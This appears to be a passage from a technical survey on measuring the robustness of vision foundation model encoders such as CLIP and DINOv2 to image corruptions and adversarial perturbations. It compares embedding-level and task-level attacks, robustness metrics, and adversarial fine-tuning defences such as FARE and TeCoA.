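In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to turn these comparisons into a score. They write an edit as a function $P(x,k)$, where $x$ is the image and $k$ is the setting that controls the edit. For JPEG compression, $k$ is the quality factor, and the set $K$ of allowed settings runs from 30 to 70. $K$ also includes a setting that leaves the image unchanged, so the original counts as one of the versions. The score $R$ measures how widely the embeddings of all these versions spread, and a higher score means a less robust encoder.

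They want $R$ to have five properties:

- $R$ always lies between 0 and 1.
- Adding settings to $K$ never lowers $R$.
- $R$ is 0 if every version has the same embedding as the original.
- $R$ is 1 if the embeddings of some of the versions add up to zero, as they do when they point evenly in all directions.
- Rotating all the embeddings together leaves $R$ unchanged.

The second property rules out a simple average of the distances, because adding harmless versions would lower the average. The fifth makes sense because rotating a linear head's weights along with the embeddings leaves its outputs unchanged.

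The definitions assume that the encoder scales every embedding to length 1, a common step that keeps only its direction. Cosine similarity then compares two embeddings by the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With $z_k$ for the embedding of $P(x,k)$, the first two measures are

$$R_{\cos} = \frac{1 - \min_{j,k \in K} \cos(z_j, z_k)}{2} \qquad R_{\text{Euc}} = \frac{\max_{j,k \in K} \|z_j - z_k\|_2}{2}$$

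$R_{\cos}$ and $R_{\text{Euc}}$ both depend only on the two versions whose embeddings are furthest apart. They also carry the same information, because $\|z_j - z_k\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos(z_j, z_k)$ for vectors of length 1, which makes $R_{\text{Euc}}$ the square root of $R_{\cos}$.

Neither measure has the fourth property. Three embeddings spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle add up to zero, so $R$ should be 1. But the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, which gives $R_{\cos} = 0.75$ and $R_{\text{Euc}} \approx 0.87$. Both measures reach 1 only if two embeddings point in exactly opposite directions.

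Liu and colleagues therefore propose a third measure, DivergenceRadius, which is the radius of the smallest ball that encloses all the embeddings:

$$R_{\text{DR}} = \min_{c}\, \max_{k \in K} \|z_k - c\|_2$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the ball and can be any point. In the example, the smallest enclosing circle has radius 1, as required. The same holds whenever a group of the embeddings adds up to zero. Their squared distances from any centre $c$ average $1 + \|c\|_2^2$, so at least one embedding is 1 or more away from $c$. A ball of radius 1 around the origin encloses every embedding, so the smallest radius is exactly 1.

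The advantage is mostly theoretical. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the edits they tested spread the embeddings this widely. Heinrich Jung's 1901 theorem also limits how much the choice can matter, because it implies that DivergenceRadius is always between 1 and about 1.41 times $R_{\text{Euc}}$.

### The worst of the ordinary edits

Blur and noise have a continuous range of settings, so testers have to sample them. Liu and colleagues used five evenly spaced settings, which for JPEG compression are quality factors of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Welzl's algorithm, a standard geometric method, then computes the smallest ball containing the resulting embeddings.

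The average radius levelled off at about five evenly spaced settings, or about 20 random ones. Even spacing always includes the two extremes of the range, where the embedding has probably moved furthest. This check covered only one CLIP encoder and JPEG compression, so five settings may be too few for other edits. A sample can underestimate the true radius but not overestimate it, because adding a setting never makes the ball smaller.

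DivergenceRadius is a worst-case measure, even though the edits are ordinary and not designed to mislead the encoder. A single version with a distant embedding can determine the radius, even if the other embeddings barely move. But the worst case covers only the settings in $K$. For Gaussian noise, $k$ is the noise strength, so the test doesn't search for the most damaging noise pattern at each strength.

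An adversarial version of the measure only needs a different perturbation set. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, used one to train FARE, the robust version of CLIP mentioned earlier. Their loss for an image $x$ is

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x') - f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

where $f_0$ is the original CLIP encoder and $f$ is the one in training. A tester who wants to measure a single encoder can use it in both places. Because every pixel can change, testers need a search such as PGD, which may miss the largest movement.

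Some studies measure much less than the worst case. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) measures the distance between the average embedding of the clean images and the average embedding of the corrupted ones. If half the embeddings move by 0.5 in one direction and the other half move by 0.5 in the opposite direction, this distance is zero. The measure can reveal a shift that all the images share, but a small distance doesn't show that each image's embedding is stable.

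### Findings for CLIP and DINOv2

Liu and colleagues tested four CLIP encoders and two DINOv2 encoders on nine kinds of edit: JPEG compression, changes in brightness and contrast, defocus blur, glass blur, elastic distortion, fog, frost and Gaussian noise. The images came from ImageNet, Food101 (photographs of 101 kinds of dish) and NYU-Depth V2 (indoor scenes with measured distances).

The clearest difference was between the two CLIP encoders that are ResNets, which slide small filters across the image, and the two that are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate each patch to all the others. Liu and colleagues paired each transformer with the ResNet closest to it in size, and the transformer's embeddings spread less under every edit and on every dataset. However, the comparison covers only two pairs of encoders, all from one developer.

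Other comparisons gave mixed results. On ImageNet, the average DivergenceRadius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for a DINOv2 encoder and 0.084 for a CLIP encoder of the same size. Under defocus blur, the order reversed, with 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Larger CLIP encoders were generally less stable than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 encoder was more stable than the smaller one.

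To see whether these movements matter in practice, Liu and colleagues added heads to two of the encoders. One classifier compared CLIP's image embeddings with embedded category names, and the other used a linear head on the largest DINOv2 encoder. The table shows their ImageNet accuracy, in percent, for some of the edits:

| Edit | CLIP with category names | DINOv2 with linear head |
|---|---|---|
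| None | 68.4 | 86.6 |
| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 |
| JPEG compression | 65.1 | 84.6 |
| Frost | 61.4 | 83.6 |
| Defocus blur | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Glass blur | 59.0 | 82.9 |

Glass blur lowered CLIP's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, the largest fall on ImageNet. These accuracies are averages over the settings of each edit, so robust accuracy would be the same or lower.

Edits that spread the embeddings more also tended to reduce accuracy more. Across the nine edits, the correlation between average spread and average loss of accuracy ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the dataset, the classifier and the measure. Within each edit, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as DivergenceRadius rose. The error of a depth-estimation head, which predicts how far away each part of a scene is, rose similarly. A line fitted to half of the test images predicted performance on the other half with small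 errors.

This makes embedding movement a useful early warning, but forecasting accuracy from it still requires labeled task data to fit the line. Some of the pattern within each edit may also come from difficult photographs, since an unusual picture may have an unstable embedding and also get a wrong answer before it is edited. Plotting the accuracy lost on each image, instead of the accuracy that remains, would help separate the two effects.

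### Movement compared with what?

An encoder that gives every image the same embedding is useless, but it has a DivergenceRadius of zero, the best possible score. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP encoder to keep the embeddings of original and compressed images close together. Training for this alone nearly produced such an encoder, with an average radius of 0.01 and ImageNet accuracy of 0.16%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing. When they added an equally weighted loss term to preserve the original embeddings, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 67.99%, almost the same as before fine-tuning.

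The problem also affects comparisons between working encoders, because some place all images closer together than others do. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) tests encoders for microscope images of tissue, using images of the same sample made with different scanners and staining methods. Two encoders, UNI and Phikon-v2, had nearly equal cosine similarities between matching images, 0.547 and 0.557. But in searches for the matching image from another scanner, the match was among the ten nearest embeddings 53.2% of the time with UNI and only 6.4% with Phikon-v2. Phikon-v2 probably places many unrelated images close together, so a movement of the same size makes the match much harder to find.

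Scoring between 0 and 1 therefore doesn't make results comparable across encoders. The vision transformers' lower DivergenceRadius could be partly due to their embeddings being closer together in general. Testers could check this by dividing each movement by the typical distance between embeddings of different images, or by adding a retrieval test like the one above.

*Sim-CLIP* (2024) makes a related objection to the Euclidean distance in FARE's loss. It argues that in a space with many dimensions, the distance between a clean image and its attacked copy may be hard to tell from the distance between unrelated categories, and it recommends cosine similarity instead. For embeddings of length 1, each measure can be calculated from the other, so the choice matters only if lengths vary. Cosine similarity ignores length, however. As Schlarmann and colleagues point out, systems such as LLaVA use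 CLIP's embeddings without rescaling them, so a change in length can affect their answers while the cosine similarity stays at 1.

### How much movement is safe

For a linear head, geometry gives a distance within which the answer cannot change. The head gives category $i$ the score $w_i \cdot z + b_i$, where $z$ is the embedding, $w_i$ is a list of weights and $b_i$ is a constant, and it chooses the category with the highest score. Let $y$ be its choice for the clean image and $j$ any other category. The margin between their scores is

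$$m_j = (w_y - w_j) \cdot z + b_y - b_j$$

If the embedding moves by $v$, the margin changes by $(w_y - w_j) \cdot v$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can lower the margin by at most the length of $w_y - w_j$ times the length of $v$. The margin therefore stays positive, and $j$ cannot overtake $y$, as long as

$$\|v\|_2 < \frac{m_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|_2}$$

The safe distance is the smallest of these limits over all the other categories. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derived the same formula in *DeepFool* for linear classifiers that work directly on an image, and showed that the shortest way to change the answer is to move along the difference between the two weight vectors.

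Suppose the margin over the closest rival is 0.3 and the difference between the two weight vectors has length 1.0, so the safe distance is 0.3. A movement of 0.25 in any direction leaves a margin of at least 0.05, so the answer stays the same. A movement of 0.35 can reduce the margin to −0.05, changing the answer to the rival.

DivergenceRadius bounds how far an embedding moves from the original. If the smallest ball around all the versions has radius $r$, no version is more than $2r$ from the original. At least one is $r$ or more away, because otherwise a smaller ball centred on the original would enclose them all. An answer is therefore safe if $2r$ is below the safe distance.

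For CLIP, the weights are the embeddings of the category names, and safe distances can be short. Suppose a photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.26 with "dog" and 0.23 with "wolf", and the two names have a similarity of 0.8. The margin is 0.03 and the difference between the name embeddings has length $\sqrt{2 - 1.6} \approx 0.63$, so the safe distance is $0.03 / 0.63 \approx 0.05$. CLIP's average DivergenceRadius under JPEG compression is larger, at 0.084.

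The guarantee also requires a proven upper limit on how far the embedding moves. Five sampled settings or a PGD search give only the largest movement found, so a result of 0.25 doesn't prove that every allowed perturbation stays below 0.3. The guarantee covers only linear heads. For a more complex head, testers would need to prove a limit on how quickly its scores can change as the embedding moves. For a head as large as LLaVA's language model, the safe distance from such a proof would probably be too short to be useful.

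### Beyond the safe distance

If an embedding moves farther than the safe distance, the direction determines whether the answer changes. In the example with a margin of 0.3, let $\theta$ be the angle between a movement of 0.35 and the most damaging direction, which is straight towards the rival. The new margin is $0.3 - 0.35\cos\theta$. It falls to −0.05 if the embedding moves straight towards the rival, stays at 0.3 if it moves sideways, and rises to 0.65 if it moves directly away. The answer changes only if $\theta$ is less than about 31 degrees.

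When an embedding has many dimensions, few directions come that close to the worst one. In DINOv2's 1,536-dimensional embedding, moving 0.35 in a random direction typically changes this margin by only about 0.009. Random pixel noise has little effect on a linear classifier for the same reason. But real edits don't move embeddings at random, and an attacker who knows the head can aim for the most damaging direction, so the average effect of moving a given distance is a poor guide to the worst effect.

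Distance alone also doesn't show whether the prediction of a head that doesn't exist yet will change. A linear head's boundary could run between any two different embeddings, however close they are, so no movement above zero is safe for every possible head. Another head's prediction could stay the same even after a large movement, if all the head's weight differences are at right angles to that movement.

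Liu and colleagues found that defocus blur spread CLIP's ImageNet embeddings more than any other edit did, but glass blur lowered accuracy more. Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, found a larger mismatch between embedding movement and performance in chest X-ray encoders. They tested four levels of brightness and contrast and measured how well a head separated images with and without each disease, using a score for which 0.5 means guessing. Embedding similarity was often lowest at the first level, falling to 0.39 for one encoder and 0.41 for another, yet the disease score was lower at the fourth level than at the first.

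At the first level, which the study calls the mildest, the brightness setting severely darkens the image by multiplying every pixel by 0.3. The study's heads also scored only 0.58 to 0.65 on clean images, so they had little performance to lose. Still, the results show that the largest movement does not always cause the largest loss.

If a head is available, testers can take the direction of an embedding's movement into account without using labels. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) counts how often an edit changes the model's answer. For CLIP, an answer flips when the moved embedding is closer to another category's name than to the name it matched before. The paper's label-flip probability is an average over edits, but a tester could instead count the images on which at least one edit causes a flip. A flip isn't always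 a new error, since it can also correct a wrong answer. The result applies only to the head in the test, so testing an encoder for wide use means attacking its embeddings and then checking the effect on several tasks.

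## Testing embeddings on downstream tasks

To find out whether a moved embedding leads to wrong answers, testers add a head to the encoder and measure its errors under attack. An embedding attack ignores the head and pushes the embedding as far as it can from its starting point. A task attack works through the head and makes its error as large as possible. With $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the head, $L$ for the head's loss and $y$ for the correct answer, the two searches are

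$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \qquad\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

Projected gradient descent can carry out both the embedding attack and the task attack. The embedding attack needs no labels, and the same perturbed image can be used for every task. The task attack must be rerun for each head, but it can steer the embedding towards that head's decision boundary. Both attacks search the same perturbation set, so the robust accuracy of an encoder with its head is at most the lower of the two measured accuracies.

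### What the tester has to fix

A task score depends on the head and how it was trained, as well as on the encoder. The head may be a single linear layer or a network with millions of weights, and a large head can add weaknesses that the encoder doesn't have. A head trained on a few blurry images leaves smaller margins than one trained on many clear ones. Comparing two encoders therefore requires the same kind of head for both, trained on the same data with the same settings.

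Vision transformers produce one embedding for each patch of the image and one for the whole image, called the class token. Classification heads often read the class token, while heads that label every pixel need the patch embeddings. Anyone designing an embedding attack therefore also has to choose whether to target the class token, the patch embeddings or both.

Testers also have to decide what the attacker knows. Anyone can download DINOv2, but a company may keep private the head it trained on DINOv2's embeddings. An embedding attack fits that situation. A task attack with full access to the head comes closer to the worst case.

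An experiment by Malik and colleagues shows how much this assumption can change a result. They added random noise to each image before it reached LLaVA's ordinary CLIP encoder. Under strong attacks, this raised scores from near zero to about the level of systems with robust encoders, even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies. But they say the noise does not protect against a fully white-box adaptive attacker, so they present it only as a black-box defence.

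### The same encoder under both attacks

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, ran both attacks on the same encoders and heads. They tested two sizes of DINOv2 and one encoder from its predecessor, DINO, each with linear heads for three tasks:

- Classification assigns one category to the image. The attack maximises cross-entropy.
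- Semantic segmentation assigns a category to every pixel. The attack, SegPGD, first concentrates on pixels that the model still gets right and gradually gives more weight to those it already gets wrong.
- Depth estimation predicts each pixel's distance from the camera. The attack maximises the average error over the pixels.

Every attack used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of size 2/255. The embedding attack targeted the class token for classification and the patch embeddings for the other two tasks.

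Without a defence, the encoders had zero classification accuracy under the task attack on all three datasets, and the embedding attack did nearly as much damage in most cases.

Kowalczuk and colleagues then fine-tuned the DINO encoder with DeACL, a defence that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022. DeACL needs no labels. It starts from an ordinary encoder $f$ and trains a robust copy $f_R$ to minimise

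$$d\big(f_R(x), f(x)\big) + 2\, d\big(f_R(x+\delta), f_R(x)\big)$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two embeddings point. Minimising the first term keeps the copy close to the original on clean images, and minimising the second keeps the embedding in place when an attack perturbs the image. The table gives the results for this encoder. Segmentation scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, where 1 is perfect. Depth scores are root-mean-square errors in metres, where lower is better.

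| Dataset | Measure | No attack | Embedding attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| STL10 | Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| ADE20k | mIoU | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Cityscapes | mIoU | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| PASCAL VOC | mIoU | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| NYU-Depth V2 | Depth error | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

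On CIFAR-10, the defence raised accuracy under the embedding attack from 0.01 to 0.73. Under the task attack, with the same budget and number of steps, it raised accuracy only from 0.00 to 0.02, so testing with the embedding attack alone would overstate the defence's benefit. Segmentation and depth follow the same pattern, with depth error under the task attack falling only from 1.79 to 1.71. The defence also reduced clean performance, most of all on Cityscapes, where mIoU dropped from 0.45 to 0.36.

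The embedding attack looks weak here partly because DeACL trained the encoder to resist that kind of attack. This training reduces how far an attacker can move an embedding, but a head's prediction can still change if the remaining movement is towards another category. Over 100 epochs of training, resistance to the embedding attack improved mostly in the first 10 or so, and resistance to the task attacks hardly improved, except on STL10.

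Zhang and colleagues had reported that DeACL resists PGD. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a mismatch of datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained, fine-tuned and tested the encoder on CIFAR-10, whereas Kowalczuk and colleagues took an encoder trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on the same dataset and tested it on others. STL10 is the exception because its images come from ImageNet, and it is also the classification dataset on which the fine-tuned encoder kept by far the most accuracy under the task attack.

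This explanation is plausible but untested. The fine-tuning used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and the tests used 8/255, which could account for some of the low scores, though not for the difference between STL10 and CIFAR-10. STL10 images are also larger, at 96 pixels a side compared with 32 for CIFAR-10. Repeating the test at 4/255 and fine-tuning a second copy on CIFAR-10 would help separate these causes. Only one encoder received the defence, so the size of the gap may differ for others.

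Whatever the cause, a benchmark that uses only embedding attacks can overstate a defended encoder's accuracy by 70 percentage points, and it will favour defences trained on the same objective. It can also overstate the robustness of undefended encoders. Switching from the embedding attack to the task attack reduced the larger DINOv2 encoder's accuracy on STL10 from 0.20 to zero and raised its depth error from 1.29 to 2.74.

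Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train an encoder against attacks on each task they intend it for. That would remove much of the convenience of a foundation model, because its developers usually can't list its future tasks.

### One perturbed image against many tasks

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) studied embedding attacks as a threat in their own right. The attack minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed embeddings after subtracting the average embedding from both. This corrects for encoders that place even unrelated images close together.

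They controlled the size of the perturbation by its average energy, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels. This corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. To compare attacks, they defined the relative efficiency of a task-agnostic attack as

$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{\text{score under task-agnostic attack} - \text{clean score}}{\text{score under task attack} - \text{clean score}}$$

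A value of 100% means that the attack does as much damage as one made for the task. These are the results for the smaller of two DINOv2 encoders on PASCAL VOC, in percent:

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Embedding attack on the class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Embedding attack on the patch embeddings | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Task attack on the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
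| Task attack on the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The attack on the patch embeddings does nearly as much damage as each head's own task attack. It also transfers between tasks much better than the segmentation attack, which leaves classification accuracy at 40.6%. On the larger encoder, the embedding attack's relative efficiency for segmentation was 102%, meaning it did slightly more damage than the segmentation attack, even though only the segmentation attack used the head. The segmentation attack's search therefore missed the most damaging perturbation, which is another reason to run both attacks and keep the worse result for each image.

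These results seem to contradict the DeACL experiment because Pulfer and colleagues tested only undefended encoders. An attack can move an undefended encoder's embedding so far that almost any head fails and the direction hardly matters, but direction matters a great deal once a defence has shortened the movement. Embedding attacks are therefore good evidence that an encoder is fragile but poor evidence that it is robust.

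Pulfer and colleagues also tested PaliGemma, which answers questions and writes captions by passing an image encoder's embeddings to a language model. Attacking only the encoder reduced the captioning score from 131.4 to 16.4. Accuracy on yes/no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76.0%, but guessing alone gets about half of those right.

### Transfer to models that the attacker has not seen

An attacker may not know which encoder a system uses, or the system's owner may have changed the encoder's weights. Pulfer and colleagues created perturbations using each of 18 public encoders and tested them on the others. The perturbations rarely transferred and followed no clear pattern when they did, although transfer was more likely between models of different sizes in the same family.

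Pulfer and colleagues made perturbations on the original DINOv2 and applied them to fine-tuned versions. Accuracy was 10.4% with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, and 92.4% when fine-tuning had adjusted all the weights. The second figure isn't a robust accuracy, because they didn't attack the fine-tuned encoder directly. It shows only that perturbations made on the public version stopped working, and an attacker who obtained or imitated the new weights might succeed far more often.

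Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, found much stronger transfer among systems built on CLIP. Their method lowers the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed embeddings separately for each patch in each layer of a public CLIP encoder. They ran it for 250 steps at 8/255, with random resizing so that the perturbation would not depend on one image size. They then tested the perturbed images on more than 20 models for segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering.

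The segmentation model SAN had an mIoU of 54.1 on clean images and 6.1 on images made by attacking CLIP, even though that attack never used SAN's head. An attack on SAN's own training loss lowered its mIoU to 7.1 but transferred poorly to another segmentation model, DeOP. It lowered DeOP's mIoU only from 48.7 to 37.2, while the images made by attacking CLIP lowered it to 5.7. Perturbations also transferred between CLIP encoders of different designs, though less evenly.

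Shared training probably explains the difference from Pulfer's results. All the target systems of Hu and colleagues contain a version of CLIP, while Pulfer's 18 encoders come from seven training methods. Transfer was much weaker when Hu and colleagues made perturbations on an encoder with the same design but trained to classify images. The larger budget and the resizing will also have helped transfer. Benchmark results on one encoder are therefore a better guide to other systems with the same pretraining than to encoders in general.

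Question answering was the least affected task, with the models keeping about 67% of their clean score on average. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models often guess from the wording of the question. A system that answers "yellow" whenever someone asks about a banana will look robust on that question even if the attack has badly distorted its representation of the image. Testers can check for this by asking the same questions with a blank image and reporting that score next to the score under attack.

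### Whether one task predicts another

Testing every encoder on every task takes a lot of compute, so it would help if an encoder's score on ImageNet predicted its scores on other tasks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared eight ResNet-50 encoders, seven trained without labels and one with them. They measured what share of its clean score each encoder lost under attack in ImageNet classification, classification on other datasets, segmentation and detection.

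For linear heads on frozen encoders, the rank correlation between the loss on ImageNet and the loss on the other classification datasets was 0.93, although eight encoders are a small sample. Fine-tuning the encoder for each dataset lowered the correlation to 0.12 for perturbations made separately for each image, but it stayed at 0.88 for universal perturbations, which apply one pattern to the whole dataset. An evaluator choosing an encoder from ImageNet results therefore needs to know whether its users will freeze it.

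ImageNet robustness did not predict robustness in segmentation or detection. Every encoder lost about three-quarters of its segmentation score under attack, and Çağatan and colleagues conclude that the attacks mostly exploit the segmentation network rather than the encoder. They may be right, since their segmentation network is much larger than the linear layers in the DINO experiment. But the encoders' losses differed by only about five percentage points, which leaves little variation for any other score to predict, so the lack of a relationship may partly be a floor effect.

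Çağatan and colleagues also measured how much the head amplifies changes in the embedding. They divided the change in the head's category scores by the change in the embedding, measuring each as 1 minus cosine similarity, averaged over images. On CIFAR-10 with linear heads, the encoder SwAV had a ratio of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%. The ratio explained 56% to 85% of the variation in losses between encoders, depending on the dataset, but much less after fine-tuning. These results come from a one-step attack, and the researchers warn that stronger attacks may behave differently.

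The main finding is that encoders trained without labels are generally more robust than the one trained with them, but on ImageNet the supervised encoder kept 34.5% accuracy under attack, higher than three of the seven others. These figures are averages over different kinds of attack, so they are not worst-case accuracies. An undefended ResNet-50 would not stay that accurate under a strong attack at the usual perturbation budgets.

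### Making CLIP robust

Many of the defences that these tests compare are fine-tuned versions of CLIP's image encoder. The earliest, from Mao and colleagues, is TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training on labelled images damages the match between CLIP's image and text embeddings, which CLIP needs to recognise categories by name. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), TeCoA was the first method to treat this as the main problem. It keeps the text embeddings fixed and trains the image encoder to place each perturbed image near the name of its category and away from the other names. If $t_k$ is the text embedding for category $k$, the loss is

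$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\, t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\, t_k)}}$$

TeCoA's training combines a task attack and a task defence in one formula, with a list of ImageNet category names as the head. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that the training uses no other names, so it can distort the embedding for any category outside ImageNet. TeCoA also doesn't constrain the length of the embedding, which can harm systems such as LLaVA.

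They designed FARE to avoid both problems. Its loss, given in the previous section, uses no text. It pulls the embedding of the perturbed image back to the place where the original CLIP put the clean one. This has a useful consequence for clean images. For any text $t$, Schlarmann and colleagues proved that

$$\big|\cos(f(x), t) - \cos(f_0(x), t)\big| \le \frac{2\,\|f(x) - f_0(x)\|_2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2}$$

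where $f_0$ is the original encoder. If fine-tuning moves an embedding by 5% of its length, no similarity with any text changes by more than 0.1. That is loose beside the margin of 0.03 in the dog-and-wolf example, but it covers every possible category name. Developers can also put the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest. The fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

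Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders on three kinds of task. In zero-shot classification, the head is the list of category names, so an attacker who knows the names knows the head. In captioning and question answering, the head is a whole language model, and the attack lowers the probability that the model gives to correct captions or answers. Captions receive a CIDEr score, which measures how closely they match several captions written by people and can exceed 100. Answers receive an accuracy in percent. The table shows LLaVA's results with three encoders at a budget of 4/255, which was also the training budget of the two robust ones:

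| Encoder | Condition | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | TextVQA | VQAv2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Clean | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
| Original CLIP | Attacked | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | Clean | 88.3 | 48.6 | 20.7 | 63.2 | 55.2 |
| TeCoA | Attacked | 35.3 | 19.5 | 9.3 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| FARE | Clean | 102.4 | 61.6 | 27.6 | 68.3 | 65.0 |
| FARE | Attacked | 40.9 | 22.8 | 10.9 | 30.5 | 26.3 |

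Like DeACL, FARE defends the embedding, but here it remains robust to task attacks that go through the language model. So training on embeddings can protect tasks, even though DeACL failed to do so. The comparison is loose because the encoders, budgets and tasks differ.

Comparisons between these defences depend on how carefully testers set up the older ones. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that the original TeCoA used a two-step attack in training, a budget of 1/255 and ten epochs. Schlarmann and colleagues got better results from it with ten attack steps, two epochs and a different optimiser. A new method that beats TeCoA at the original settings may do so because of those settings, so a benchmark should fix the training recipe, or at least state it.

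More recent methods combine the two ideas. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two of them. PMG-AFT trains on the task while matching the original model's predictions. AdvFLYP trains on image–text pairs from the web and matches both the original model's predictions and its embeddings. The paper's own method limits how far an image's embedding may drift, and the limit depends on how the text encoder responds nearby.

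### Robust encoders inside multimodal language models

Malik and colleagues argue that FARE and similar methods have a ceiling, because an encoder that must stay close to CLIP's embeddings can't move far enough from CLIP's weaknesses. They compared these methods with encoders free of that constraint and trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model around the new encoders. At 8/255 under their strongest attack, the results were:

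| Encoder | Adversarial training | Mean caption score | Mean question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | Fine-tuning of CLIP on ImageNet | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 (AT) | ImageNet only | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H | Web image–text pairs, then ImageNet | 32.9 | 21.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web image–text pairs only | 41.6 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, and its clean scores are close to CLIP's. The gain over FARE is large, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. The unconstrained encoder trained only on ImageNet did worse than FARE, although it is also smaller. Large-scale adversarial training on images with text looks like the more important factor, which is the point Malik and colleagues stress most.

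They also tried adversarial training of the whole system using the language model's loss. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, this lowered the mean clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strongest attack still reduced scores on both tasks to zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised attacked question accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. Allowing the encoder to change during this stage lowered the attacked caption score from 43.5 to 35.1, so the training worked best when it adjusted only the parts after the encoder.

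Training LLaVA with an encoder to see whether it is suitable is slow, so Malik and colleagues propose a faster check. They fit a linear map from the robust encoder's embeddings to CLIP's, use CLIP's category names as the head, and measure zero-shot accuracy under a ten-step attack at 1/255. The encoders that did well on this check also did well inside LLaVA. The check is a sensible way to choose candidates, but its attack budget is too small for it to replace the full test.

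### Combining the tasks

Benchmarks with several tasks usually report the mean score, which can hide a large difference on one task. In the comparison by Çağatan and colleagues, the encoders Barlow Twins and VICReg have nearly identical scores under attack on ImageNet (36.5 and 37.0), on other classification datasets (37.8 and 37.7) and in segmentation (20.5 for both). In detection, however, Barlow Twins scores 21.9 and VICReg 14.0. Their means across the four are close, at 29.2 and 27.3, but choosing VICReg over Barlow Twins for a detector would reduce the score under attack by more than a third.

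Ranking the eight encoders by their worst task instead of their mean changes the order. MoCoV3 has the best mean, but Barlow Twins has the best worst-task score, and SwAV moves from sixth place to second. Averages across question-answering tasks hide similar differences. In the tests by Malik and colleagues, FARE and Sim-CLIP, a related method, have means of 14.2% and 13.1% under the strongest attack. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs, FARE scores 23.9% and Sim-CLIP 13.2%, but Sim-CLIP scores higher on two of the other three sets.

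Both the mean and the minimum need scores in comparable units. The LLaVA means in the table above combine caption scores with accuracies, and COCO caption scores affect them most because they have the widest range. FARE leads TeCoA by 2.3 points on average, but the lead would be 1.2 points without COCO captions. A raw minimum will nearly always be the TextVQA score, because TextVQA is difficult even without an attack.

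Dividing by a clean score solves the problem of units, but the choice of clean score can reverse the ranking. If each encoder's attacked score is divided by its own clean score, TeCoA keeps 44% on average and FARE 40%. TeCoA wins because its clean scores are lower. Dividing by the original CLIP's clean score charges each defence for the clean performance it gave up, and FARE then leads by 34% to 31%. With $A_t$ for an encoder's attacked score on task $t$ and $C_t$ for the undefended reference's clean score, the two summaries over $T$ tasks are

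$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{A_t}{C_t} \qquad\qquad \text{worst} = \min_{t} \frac{A_t}{C_t}$$

On these four tasks, the worst value is 29% for FARE and 25% for TeCoA, both on TextVQA. For depth estimation, where lower error is better, testers must first convert the error into a score that rises with quality.

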